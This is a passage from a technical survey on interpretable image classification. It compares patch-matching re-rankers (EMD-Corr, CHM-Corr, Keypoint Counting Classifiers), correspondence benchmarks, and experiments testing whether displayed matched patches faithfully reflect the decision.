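On birds, CHM-Corr did worse than both kNN and EMD-Corr. With ImageNet embeddings it classified 53.65% of the test photographs correctly, about one point below kNN and more than six below EMD-Corr. With iNaturalist embeddings it reached 83.27%, roughly two points below both. CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr differ in their matches, patch weights and scores, so the gap between them can't be attributed to bad correspondences alone. Choosing the five most similar pairs may be part of the problem, because two species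 that differ only in a stripe on the head will still have five patches that match very well.

### Counting keypoints

Both 2022 classifiers score each candidate and then hold a vote. In *Keypoint Counting Classifiers* (KCC), Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2025) instead count the matches themselves as votes. KCC works with any well-trained vision transformer, a type of network that represents an image as a grid of patch embeddings, usually called tokens. Most of their experiments use DINOv2, a transformer which was trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. KCC needs no further training of the transformer and no trained classification layer.

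The program first separates the object from its background with two existing models, Grounding DINO and Segment Anything. It divides the object into 8 or 12 segments by grouping neighboring locations with similar tokens, and places a keypoint at the center of each segment. It represents segment i by the mean of its Kᵢ tokens:

μᵢ = (1/Kᵢ) Σ z, summed over the tokens z in segment i

The program uses the same procedure to segment each class's ten reference images, called prototypes, in advance. To save memory, it compares the query only with the prototypes closest to the query overall, so this method also has a coarse first stage.

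A query segment and a prototype segment match if they are mutual nearest neighbors. The prototype segment must be the closest of all the segments in all the retained prototypes, and the query segment must be the closest of all the query's segments to it. The score of a class c is its share of the matches:

score(c) = matches with prototypes of class c / all matches

Suppose the query is an image of an ibex, divided into four segments, and the retained prototypes are two ibexes and a bighorn sheep. The cosine distances are invented.

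| Query segment | Nearest prototype segment | That segment's nearest query segment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horns | Horns of ibex 1 (0.10) | Horns | One match for ibex |
| Head | Head of ibex 2 (0.15) | Head | One match for ibex |
| Body | Body of bighorn (0.20) | Body | One match for bighorn |
| Legs | Body of bighorn (0.30) | Body | No match |

Ibex wins with two of the three matches, a score of 0.67. The query's legs drop out because the bighorn's body is closer to the query's body than to the query's legs. Each query segment can match at most once, so no more than 8 or 12 votes decide a label, and often far fewer. Here, the label would have changed if the query's head had matched the bighorn's head instead.

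Every match counts the same, however close it is. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a distinctive beak is better evidence of a species than an ordinary wing, but they chose equal weights so that a reader only has to count the matches. A typical explanation involves two or three images.

KMEx, a 2024 method that also needs no retraining, is the natural comparison. It uses the whole image to find the query's nearest prototype, gives the query that prototype's label, and shows the prototype with a heatmap. The table also includes results with CLIP, a transformer trained on images and their captions.

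| Accuracy (%) | KCC, DINOv2 | KMEx, DINOv2 | KCC, CLIP | KMEx, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 birds | 82.2 | 85.0 | 57.6 | 61.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 44.8 | 59.4 | 64.0 | 68.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 90.0 | 94.0 | 75.4 | 75.0 |

Counting matches was less accurate than comparing whole images in five of the six cases, and only 0.4 points more accurate in the sixth. Wickstrøm and colleagues accept the lower accuracy in exchange for clearer explanations, which they also tested on people. But the two methods differ in more than matching. KCC also ignores the background, reduces an object to a few averaged segments, and discards the distances once it has its matches, and any of these could lower its accuracy.

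The large gap on cars has more to do with the embeddings. KCC gained 19 points on cars just by switching from DINOv2 to CLIP, though it lost almost 25 on birds. Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude instead that such specific categories still require supervised training. DINOv2's embeddings do contain the information needed to identify cars, since ProtoS-ViT, which trains extra layers on top of a fixed DINOv2, reached 93.5%. Comparing the embeddings directly, by whole image or by segment, does not recover that information.

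### Transport, voting and mutual neighbors compared

The three ways of matching go wrong in different situations.

| | Optimal transport (EMD-Corr) | Hough voting (CHM-Corr) | Mutual neighbors (KCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated parts, such as a car's wheels | Splits the weight among equally good partners | Prefers the wheel with similar surroundings | Small differences in distance decide which wheels pair up |
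| A part hidden in one image | Its weight must still go somewhere, though the pair may miss the top five | Still predicts a position; a low similarity may keep the pair out of the top five | Can leave the part unmatched |
| Many patches matched to one | Limited by the weight of the receiving patch | Unlimited | Impossible |
| Position of the parts | Ignored during matching | Used explicitly | Ignored during matching |

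The transport step ignores position more completely than the displayed boxes suggest. Shuffling a candidate's 49 patch embeddings would not change the average embedding, the patch weights or the minimum transport cost. EMD-Corr compares which parts two images contain, but any information about how those parts are arranged has to come from the embeddings, each of which reflects some of its patch's surroundings. The same applies to KCC, although a transformer adds positional information to every token.

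Mutual matching is the only one of the three that can reject a part altogether. But KCC compares distances only with each other and sets no maximum. The closest pair of segments overall is always a mutual match, so KCC finds at least one match even if the query belongs to none of its classes.

### How accurate the correspondences are

Researchers test matchers on photographs in which people have marked the same points, such as the tip of an ear or the corner of a window. The usual measure is the percentage of correct keypoints (PCK). A prediction counts as correct if

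distance from the true point ≤ α × max(width, height)

where width and height are those of the box around the object, or of the whole image on some benchmarks, and α is usually 0.1. For an object 200 pixels across, the prediction can be off by 20 pixels.

SPair-71k, the most common hard benchmark, has about 71,000 pairs of photographs in 18 categories, with large differences in viewpoint and size. *Semantic Correspondence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects published results on it and adds its own controlled tests. The table combines those figures with Min and Cho's.

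| Matcher | Training on SPair-71k keypoints | PCK on SPair-71k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 embeddings alone | None | 26.8 |
| CHM trained on PF-PASCAL, as in CHM-Corr | None | 30.1 |
| CHM | Whole network | 46.3 |
| CHM, journal version | Whole network | 51.3 |
| DINOv2 embeddings alone | None | 54.4 |
| DINOv2 combined with Stable Diffusion, an image generator | None | 60.4 |
| DINOv2 with neighborhood voting | Voting step only | 61.9 |
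| DINOv2 | Last two blocks | 85.1 |
| DINOv2 with neighborhood voting | Last block and voting step | 85.2 |

The matching network in CHM-Corr therefore placed about three in ten points correctly on SPair-71k. It placed 91.6% correctly on PF-PASCAL, where both photographs show the object from the same viewpoint and the tolerance depends on the size of the whole image. The matching that CHM-Corr requires falls between the two in difficulty. Its first stage tends to retrieve photographs that resemble the query, which should make matching easier, but most of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are not among PF-PASCAL's 20.

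PCK also measures something slightly different from the accuracy the classifier depends on. CHM-Corr rounds each prediction to a cell about 34 pixels wide, so a point can fail the PCK test and still land in the right cell, or pass and land in a neighboring one. The benchmark scores only points visible in both photographs, while CHM-Corr also matches grid points on background and hidden parts, which may have no correct match.

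Better embeddings have improved matching more than better matching rules have. Voting raised the 2021 network's accuracy from 21.6% to 46.3%. In controlled tests by Zhang and colleagues, a similar step added 7.5 points to a frozen DINOv2 and 3.5 points to one with its last block retrained. Retraining one more block gave about the same result as voting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the embeddings largely set the limit on accuracy.

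Even the best matchers are imprecise. The version of DINOv2 that scored 85.1% at the usual tolerance scored 73.3% when the tolerance was halved and 17.5% when it was cut to a tenth, which is 2 pixels for the 200-pixel object.

Parts that look alike and differ mainly in position, such as an animal's left and right paws, are particularly hard to match. GeoAware-SC addresses this by adapting the embeddings and training on altered images. It reached 82.9% on SPair-71k, against 74.6% for an earlier method with the same underlying networks, though training on altered images was not the only change. Confusing left and right may do little harm to a classifier, because matching a left wing to a right wing still compares plumage with plumage. Matching a beak to a branch is much worse for the label. Even so, a left-right mismatch will look wrong to anyone who follows the lines between the boxes in the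 picture.

### Matchers inside classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues tried CHM and two of its predecessors, NC-Net and ANC-Net, as the correspondence network in their classifier. They kept CHM because it was the fastest and most accurate, but did not report classification numbers for the other two. Kim (2024), in *Efficient Semantic Matching With Hypercolumn Correlation*, notes that researchers have also used semantic correspondence for few-shot classification. KCC uses DINOv2's embeddings in a classifier, but without any training on keypoints. The retrained versions of DINOv2 that now lead the benchmark do not appear to have been tested in a re-ranking classifier.

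Nguyen and colleagues provide a small clue about whether better matching would improve labeling. They ran CHM-Corr with three versions of the matching network that differ in how the voting weights are shared. In Min and Cho's tests, the version with 220 shared weights in its main voting step placed 91.6% of PF-PASCAL points correctly, compared with 90.7% for the version without sharing. Inside the classifier, however, the version without sharing labeled images more accurately at seven of the eight thresholds, by at most 0.38 points, or 19 images out of 5,000.

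A much better matcher might still make a visible difference, but the benefit is probably limited because these networks learn to match a beak with a beak even when the birds look nothing alike. A perfect matcher would find the beak, wing and tail in every bird on the shortlist, whatever its species, so the ranking would depend entirely on how well the scoring network distinguishes one beak from another.

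## Four views of what matched patches provide

A re-ranking classifier's label depends on its patch matches, the embeddings that score them, and the shortlist it starts from. Researchers therefore disagree about what a display of matched patches gives the user. Some hold that the matches are the decision itself. Critics reply that the displayed patches leave out much of what the network compared. A third group would match regions only after an accurate whole-image model has made its choice. A fourth would have a trained network make the comparison and would show people examples from competing categories.

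### The matching is the decision

Rudin argues for models that are interpretable by design, and rejects the common belief that such models must be less accurate. She argues that a limited amount of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that a person can follow. She therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that such a rule would probably keep black boxes out of these decisions almost entirely.

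Rudin begins with how people explain visual judgments. An expert identifying a bird points to parts of the picture and says why they matter. She wants networks to reach their decisions through such parts, so that the explanation describes how the decision was actually made. Heatmaps don't meet this standard, because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of her examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on the same photograph of a dog.

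Rudin's positive example is ProtoPNet, a network that learns typical parts of each category during training, such as the head of a blue jay. It labels a new picture using a weighted sum of the picture's similarities to those parts. Rudin stresses that the similarities shown to the user are the model's actual computations.

Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to pairs of pictures. Optimal transport can explain what makes two pictures similar because its total splits into contributions from pairs of parts, whereas most explanation methods deal only with the output for a single picture. They are concerned with surveillance and access control, where a mistaken match can do harm.

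The 2022 paper by Nguyen and colleagues adds that a whole training image is an incomplete explanation because the user can't tell which part of it the classifier used. Matched boxes provide both an example and a location. They are arguably faithful by construction, because the five pairs alone set each candidate's score and so determine which 20 candidates vote. Once the shortlist is fixed, anyone with the pairs and their scores could work out the label by hand. Using only five pairs also lets the classifier exclude misleading surroundings.

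Matched patches also have a practical benefit, because someone who can see which training photographs and regions produced a mistake can correct or replace those photographs. Rudin saw a similar benefit in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. The algorithms her team tried performed about equally well, but interpreting the results and then repairing the data led to significant improvements.

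If this view is right, covering the displayed patches in the query should change the label more often than covering the same number of other patches. Re-ranking should also help most on pictures where the background or an added pattern misleads whole-image comparison.

### The boxes leave out part of the comparison

Critics of ProtoPNet accept that it computes the similarities it displays. They object that the network compares embeddings, while the user sees pieces of photographs. The explanation works only if similarity between embeddings corresponds to similarity between the pieces.

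In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state this requirement as follows: the network should represent two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. They derive it from a definition of interpretability with two conditions. The system must describe its decision in simple terms that mean something to the user, and the description must match the system's internal reasoning.

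A network may give similar embeddings to two patches that look nothing alike to a person, or very different embeddings to two patches that a person can hardly tell apart. Hoffmann and colleagues produced both kinds of mismatch by changing images in ways that people barely notice. They describe their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that these explanations are generally useful. They worry more about medical images, where a doctor may hope to learn from the network which patterns matter, than about birds, where anyone can spot an absurd match.

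Location is a separate problem. The receptive field of a patch embedding is the region of the input image that can influence it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, point out that users usually take the displayed box to be the receptive field, when the receptive field often extends well beyond it. They define a measure of the gap. Let s(x) be the map of similarities between a stored part and every location in picture x. The spatial misalignment is

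Δ = max ‖s(x) − s(x̄)‖

where x̄ can be any picture that differs from x only outside the displayed region. If Δ is 0, nothing outside that region affects the similarities.

In ResNet-50, the sizes and strides of the layers give each patch in the last grid a receptive field more than 400 pixels across, wider than the 224-pixel input. Almost any pixel in the picture could therefore affect any of the 49 embeddings. Pixels near the patch usually have the most influence, though, so the box is still informative.

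Vision transformers mix information even more freely, because each token can draw on every other token from the first layer onward. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) argue that after a few layers, a token on a bird's head also carries evidence from the rest of the picture. They call an explanation region-faithful if the model computes the evidence for each region from that region alone. They object to boxes drawn over ordinary deep embeddings, but still believe in explaining decisions through parts. Their own classifier encodes each part separately to meet this definition.

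Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, argue that people who see two similar boxes tend to assume the network matched them for the same reasons a person would, which is a form of visual confirmation bias. They replaced the stored bird parts in one network with patches from photographs of cars, and the network could still classify birds. They warn that such manipulation may be hard to notice when a display shows only small patches.

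All these critics studied networks that compare pictures with a learned set of parts, so applying their arguments to EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr is an inference. The point about receptive fields should apply directly, because the re-rankers also compare deep embeddings. The problem may be worse for CHM-Corr, since its matching network selects each match partly by the votes of neighboring locations, which the boxes don't show. The car demonstration has no close counterpart, because a re-ranker stores no learned parts and shows the user whole training photographs.

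Criticisms of how ProtoPNet draws its boxes don't apply well to the re-rankers either, because ProtoPNet draws a rectangle around the highest values on an enlarged similarity map, while the re-rankers mark fixed grid cells. Wickstrøm and colleagues, who also want matches to determine the label, cite the criticism that ProtoPNet's rectangles can cover more than the area that matched, and they display points instead. A point avoids exaggerating the size of the match, but it gives no more information about the receptive field than a box does.

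On this view, altering the query image outside the displayed boxes should change the similarity scores of the patches inside them, and sometimes the label. If the scores barely change, the critics' argument doesn't apply to re-rankers.

### Matching afterwards, to help people check

Biologists who monitor wildlife often have to decide whether two photographs show the same giraffe. Older programs such as HotSpotter matched small local details and could display the matches that produced each result. Deep networks are more accurate and handle larger databases, but biologists who switch to them lose those displays and take longer to verify the results.

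In *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability*, Shrack, Haucke and colleagues (2025) think biologists can have both accuracy and explainability. Their program, PAIR-X, leaves the trained network unchanged and adds matched regions after the network has scored a pair of photographs. The matches don't affect the score, so they can't reduce accuracy. PAIR-X needs to run only on pairs that someone will inspect.

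The case for this approach depends on an expert making the final decision. Giraffe specialists often review five to twenty candidates for each new photograph, and mistakes can distort population estimates for endangered species. The expert can see both photographs, so the matches only have to show which details to check. If a line joins two spots with different shapes, the expert can reject the pair, whatever the network relied on.

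Shrack and colleagues therefore judge their displays by how plausible they look. They want matches to look sensible when both images show the same animal and odd when they show different ones. This is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system, whose users learned to trust answers that came with highlighted words. PAIR-X has a stronger connection to its model, though, because it matches the network's internal activations and keeps the matches it estimates contributed most to the score.

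Rudin's objection to separate explanations still applies, since PAIR-X could misrepresent what the network did. Such an error would do little harm to an expert comparing two spotted coats. It would be more serious in another use that Shrack and colleagues propose, checking whether a network relies on irrelevant background.

They also acknowledge that the method can mislead when animals lack distinctive markings. For example, PAIR-X will match the eyes and noses of two different dogs of the same breed. People may recognize such animals by subtle differences in proportion, which lines between matching parts don't capture.

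This view predicts that, among pairs with the same similarity score from the network, the matches will look more plausible when both photographs show the same animal. Experts who see the matches should also catch more errors, or catch them faster. If the matches look just as plausible for wrong pairs, they don't help experts check the results.

### Training the comparison and showing rival categories

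In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Valerie Chen and colleagues (2023) present a method that drops patch matching. Chen's three co-authors had earlier built EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. The four make separate arguments about how to compare images and which images to show people.

The first argument is that an image classifier's embeddings may not separate similar categories well enough for a fixed formula to tell them apart. In tests, both cosine distance and the Earth Mover's Distance did poorly at choosing among a classifier's most probable bird species. The proposed alternative is a second network, the comparator, trained to judge whether two pictures belong to the same category. Many of its training pairs show different but similar species, so it must learn the small differences between them. The comparator then adjusts the first classifier's confidence in each probable label. This approach suits organizations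 that depend on a classifier they can't easily retrain.

Their argument about examples applies to their own earlier work. The 2022 display shows up to five training images, all from the predicted category. The classifier selects these images because they resemble the query, so they look convincing even when the label is wrong. Someone who doesn't know how many similar terns there are may see a row of Caspian terns and accept the label. PCNN (probable-class nearest neighbors) instead shows one image from each of the most probable categories, so the user can see the alternatives.

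Rudin indirectly supports this when she criticizes researchers who show heatmaps only for the correct label, since readers can't tell whether the heatmaps for other labels look the same. Five good matches to a Caspian tern are similarly weak evidence if an elegant tern would match just as well.

The two proposals don't depend on each other. A re-ranker could display matched patches for several rival species, and a comparator could improve labels without anyone seeing the images it used. The comparator also outputs only one number for each pair of pictures, with no breakdown by region, which is a drawback for users who want to know why the pictures match. In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows how the labels were reordered but not how the first classifier arrived at them. They also caution that showing alternatives could reduce users' confidence enough to harm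 urgent decisions.

If they are right, a trained comparator should label similar species more accurately than explicit patch matching built on the same kind of network. People who see rival categories should reject more wrong predictions than people who see only the predicted one. They should also make better decisions overall. Rejecting more wrong predictions is not enough evidence, since someone who doubted every label would do that too.

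### Where the views part

The sharpest disagreement is about faithfulness. Both sides can cite the same kind of experiment, which changes pixels inside or outside the boxes and records the effect on the scores and the label. Shrack and colleagues can accept a less faithful display as long as it helps an expert check a match.

Re-ranking should make a classifier more robust to shifted data if five good matches let it ignore misleading surroundings, but choosing the right patches removes only part of the problem if the surroundings have already influenced the patch embeddings. The 2022 paper also suggests that classifiers with learned parts may cope less well with shifted images than ones that look up training photographs, and the same could be true of a comparator trained on ordinary photographs.

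The views also differ on what people need to judge a prediction. Matched boxes show where two pictures are similar, while examples from rival categories show what else the picture being labeled could be. Even if the boxes show the similarities accurately, a user might still be unable to spot a wrong label.

Finally, these methods require extra computation. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr match 50 candidates for every query, even if no one looks at the result. The comparator makes only ten comparisons per query but needs training first. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, computing time and analysts' time cost less than a flawed model. That argument is more convincing for medical diagnosis than for an app that identifies garden birds.

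## Whether the displayed patches are what decided the label

An EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr display shows up to five training images, with five patches marked on each and the matching patches marked on the query. The program chose the label by scoring 250 pairs of patches and taking a vote among 20 images. The embeddings it compared also depend on pixels well outside the marked squares. So the displayed patches could all be genuine matches and still not account for the label.

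### When re-ranking can change the label

The whole-image stage limits what patch matching can do. Patch matching can't assign a category that is missing from the shortlist, or change the result when one category fills most of it.

Suppose m of the 50 candidates have the leading label, with m at least 30, and r have the label of its strongest rival. The worst ordering for the leader puts all 50 − m other candidates in the top 20. The leader then keeps

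20 − (50 − m) = m − 30 votes

and the rival gets r. The leader therefore wins under every possible ordering if m − 30 > r. The rival can't have more than 50 − m candidates, so the leader is always safe when m − 30 > 50 − m, which means m > 40. With 41 candidates it wins by at least 11 votes to 9. With 40, the vote could end in a tie. Fewer candidates are enough when the opposition is divided: 36 will do if no other label has more than five.

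For queries like these, EMD-Corr would output the same label even if it scored the patches at random. No species in CUB-200 has enough training images to guarantee this, so a bad ordering could change the label.

Re-ranking often leaves the label unchanged even when it could change it, and in those cases kNN would have given the same label without any patch matching. On ImageNet, EMD-Corr's accuracy was 0.16 points higher than kNN's, a difference of 80 photographs out of 50,000, so re-ranking must have changed at least 80 labels. On birds with ImageNet embeddings, the gain of 5.57 points means it changed at least 323 labels out of 5,794. The true numbers are higher if re-ranking also made some correct labels wrong.

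A label also rarely depends on one training image. If ibex leads bighorn sheep by 12 votes to 7, three sheep have to replace three ibexes in the top 20 before the label changes. A user who finds one unconvincing pair of boxes has found a weak vote, which may not affect the label.

### What the display leaves out

The display shows at most five neighbors, all from the winning category, so it covers at most 25 of the 250 scored pairs. If ibex wins with 8 votes against 7 for bighorn sheep and 5 for other animals, the user sees five ibexes and a confidence of 40%. None of the sheep appear, although their patches matched almost as well. A display with fewer than five images is more informative about the vote, because it means the winning category had fewer than five votes.

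Networks that compare images with learned parts have a similar gap. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, point out that the displayed parts often contribute less than half of the final score. They propose printing, next to the picture, the share of the score that those parts explain. A re-ranker's display could include a similar note, such as that it covers five of the eight votes for the winning label and none of the other twelve votes.

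In EMD-Corr, the five displayed pairs also depend on the 44 or so unmarked query patches. In the earlier cross-correlation example, the weights were 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Suppose those three patches are the query's head, body and sky, and a rock face replaces the sky. If the rock's similarity to the candidate is 0.3, the same as the body's, the weights become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The largest possible flow from the head falls from 0.67 to 0.50, although the head hasn't changed. The rock's weight must also flow to the candidate's patches, where it may take up room that the head or body was using. The candidate's weights change too. In CHM-Corr, the other patches can affect which pairs the program chooses, but not how each pair scores.

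### How far a patch reaches beyond its box

The receptive field of ResNet-50's last layer is wider than the image because it grows at every stage of the network.

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of the layer before it. If the window is k cells wide, and neighboring cells in the layer's input lie j pixels apart in the original image, the layer widens the receptive field by

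(k − 1) × j pixels

Some layers compute an output only at every second position, which doubles j for the layers after them, so windows late in the network cover much more of the image than early ones. The arithmetic below is for ResNet-50, in the TorchVision version that the 2022 classifiers use on ImageNet. The network's 1 by 1 convolutions don't widen the area covered.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Layers that widen the field | Receptive field afterwards (pixels) | Spacing of cells afterwards (pixels) |
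|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | One, 7 by 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Max pooling | One, 3 by 3 | 11 | 4 |
| Stage 1 | Three, 3 by 3 | 35 | 4 |
| Stage 2 | Four, 3 by 3 | 91 | 8 |
| Stage 3 | Six, 3 by 3 | 267 | 16 |
| Stage 4 | Three, 3 by 3 | 427 | 32 |

The final field extends 213 pixels in every direction from its center. The layers' padding puts that center at the upper left corner of the patch's 32-pixel square, so the box is off by about 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically.

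Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, measured how much of an image matters to a single similarity score. They used prototype relevance propagation (PRP), which traces a score backward through the network to the pixels, and blacked out the most relevant pixels first. In ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, the similarity score for a stored part fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the image was blacked out, which is about the area of one patch in a 7 by 7 grid. ProtoTree, which sends an image through a decision tree of learned parts, needed about 7% blacked out for the same drop. The pixels that matter can thus cover an area as small as a displayed box, but they may lie outside it.

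Vision transformers have no such gradual widening, because their tokens exchange information through global attention in every layer. If zᵢ is the embedding of token i, the layer computes

sᵢⱼ = (A zᵢ)·(B zⱼ) / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

and adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V zⱼ to the token. A, B and V are matrices that the network learns, and d is the length of the lists A zᵢ and B zⱼ. The number aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. Exponentials are always positive, so every token contributes something to every other token from the first layer on. With patches 14 pixels wide, as in DINOv2, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 256 tokens, and a token on the goat's horn can take in the sky in a single step.

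Some tokens mostly carry information from other parts of the image. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that transformers store information about the whole image in tokens from empty areas, such as plain background. Adding a few spare tokens, called registers, gives the network another place to store it. The paper's classifier uses only the patch tokens of a fixed DINOv2. When the DINOv2 had registers, the classifier's accuracy on birds rose from 83.3% to 88.3%, and the share of its evidence that fell on the bird rose from 73.5% to 95.0%.

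The amount of whole-image information in patch tokens also varies between transformers. Zimmermann and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the average patch token and the token that summarizes the image, and found 0.44 for the medium-sized DINOv2 and 0.02 for the large one. This measure is rough because it uses the average token rather than individual patches. Still, a re-ranker built on a transformer could match two patches of empty sky because both tokens hold a summary of an ibex. Keypoint Counting Classifiers avoid the most obvious cases by discarding the background before placing keypoints, but the tokens they keep have already exchanged information with the ones they discard.

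### Experiments on networks with learned parts

How much this matters in practice is a question for experiments. Several groups have run them on ProtoPNet and its relatives.

For each test photograph of a bird, Sacha and colleagues found the learned part with the highest similarity and drew the box in the usual way. A program then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower that similarity. The table gives the results for ProtoPNet and three later variants, all using ResNet-34. The shift in the box is the percentage of the combined area of the old and new boxes that lies in only one of them.

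| Network | Shift in the box (%) | Drop in the part's similarity (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |

Pixels outside the box clearly affect both the score and the label. But the program searched for the most harmful changes it could find, so the figures are close to a worst case, and an ordinary change of background would have a smaller effect.

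TesNet's result is probably the best guide to how the re-rankers would behave. Its similarities fell far less than ProtoPNet's, which Sacha and colleagues attribute mainly to its similarity function. That function projects patch embeddings onto the learned parts instead of measuring the straight-line distance between them. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr use cosine similarity, which, like projection, depends on direction. But TesNet's accuracy still fell by almost six points. A re-ranker could be just as sensitive, since its candidates have already passed a similarity test and small differences in score may decide their order.

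The dependence on surroundings comes partly from how the network is trained. When Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles in half of the training images, the same attack lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy only from 78.6% to 77.0%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs rose slightly. A re-ranker would benefit only if its embeddings came from a network trained this way.

Xu-Darme and colleagues ran the opposite experiment and blacked out the pixels that a display marks as important. They removed up to 2% of the image in steps of 0.1% and averaged the part's remaining similarity over the steps. A low average means the display marked the right pixels. For comparison, they also removed pixels chosen with PRP and pixels chosen at random.

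| Share of similarity left | Pixels in the network's own display | Pixels chosen by PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

ProtoTree's own display did barely better than chance. It also made the network look biased toward the background when it was actually comparing birds. On test images, 51.9% of the patches it marked lay almost entirely on the background, compared with 0.5% when PRP chose the pixels.

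ProtoTree's figures are more relevant to re-rankers than ProtoPNet's because ProtoTree keeps only the single best grid cell and marks the area around it. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr do nearly the same thing five times. The networks are also related. Nguyen and colleagues took their bird embeddings from a ResNet-50 that the ProtoTree project had trained on iNaturalist, and Xu-Darme and colleagues also started from a ResNet-50 trained on iNaturalist. ProtoTree then adjusts the network further, so the re-rankers' boxes may be either more accurate or less accurate than ProtoTree's. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to treat a box on the sky as proof that the classifier relied on the sky.

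Xu-Darme and colleagues go further and argue that comparing distances between embeddings is not enough to make a classifier interpretable, even when the display marks the right pixels, because similarity between embeddings can differ from similarity in appearance. Hoffmann and colleagues produced this mismatch in two experiments.

Their first experiment made ProtoPNet locate a bird's head on its stomach. They added noise too faint to see, at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, to photographs that the network classified correctly. The noise raised the similarity between a stored part and an arbitrary patch, and lowered it at the original location. They tried this with the five best-matching parts on each of 200 test images and counted an image as a success if the match for at least one part moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of images with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training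 the networks on attacked images cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell by about 20 percentage points.

In the other experiment, which involved no attack, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression, which leaves faint marks, to the photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. Accuracy was between 80% and 82% on test images with the same compression, but fell to between 45% and 50% on the original test images, which a person can barely tell from the compressed ones. The networks had learned to use the compression marks, but the patches they displayed still showed heads and wings.

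The compression result should apply directly to EMD-Corr. If the photographs of some category share a camera, a website or a file format, the embeddings of their patches may share traces of it. EMD-Corr would then match two heads partly because of those traces, but the boxes would show only the heads. The noise experiment is harder to transfer because ProtoPNet compares every image with the same stored parts, which gives an attacker a fixed target, whereas a re-ranker makes a new set of matches for each of 50 candidates. An attacker could probably disturb the boxes on one displayed neighbor in the same way, but the 99.5% figure is not evidence that the label or the whole display would be as easy to control.

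Turbé and colleagues discuss a weakness of all experiments that black out or alter pixels. The altered picture is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network's output may change for that reason alone. They instead used FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with five parts (beak, eye, foot, tail and wing). Its makers can leave out a part and still produce a clean picture. The table shows four networks' scores, on scales from 0 to 1. Correctness compares the importance an explanation gives each part with the effect of deleting it. Contrastivity measures whether the explanation picks out the parts that distinguish one species from another. Consistency measures whether a learned part always corresponds to the same part of the bird.

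| Network | Correctness | Contrastivity | Consistency | Learned parts used per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 20 |
| ProtoViT | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 504 |
| ProtoFM | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 6 |

The researchers built ProtoFM and adapted the measures themselves, so its lead deserves some caution. PIP-Net gave the shortest and most consistent explanations, which would appeal to readers, but they failed completely to identify the parts that told the species apart. A re-ranker could fail in the same way, for example by matching heads with heads on every candidate when two species differ in the tail.

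### Useful patches and sensible-looking patches

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the patches that help a classifier most are the ones a person would choose. They built CHM-Corr+, a version of CHM-Corr for birds that compares body parts from ornithologists' identification guides instead of selecting its own patches. People had already marked these parts, such as the beak, tail and right wing, in CUB-200. CHM-Corr+ takes the patches that contain them, uses CHM-Corr's matching network to find the matching patches in each candidate, and adds up the similarities.

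| Patches compared | Accuracy on CUB-200 (%) |
|---|---|
| Five chosen by CHM-Corr | 83.27 |
| Up to 5 marked body parts | 81.54 |
| Up to 10 marked body parts | 82.34 |
| Up to 15 marked body parts | 82.27 |

The first two rows differ by about 100 of 5,794 photographs. With ImageNet embeddings the difference was larger, at 53.65% against 49.63%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the patches chosen by the program matter more than the body parts chosen by experts, even though the program's patches don't always cover the bird.

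However, the two methods differ in how they choose patches as well as where the patches are. CHM-Corr can use a different five patches for each candidate, while CHM-Corr+ has to use the same few every time, even if one shows a foot half hidden by grass. If a part such as the right wing is out of sight, CHM-Corr+ has fewer patches to compare. Some of CHM-Corr's advantage may come from being able to choose patches for each candidate. A fairer test would let CHM-Corr choose its five best matches from patches on the bird.

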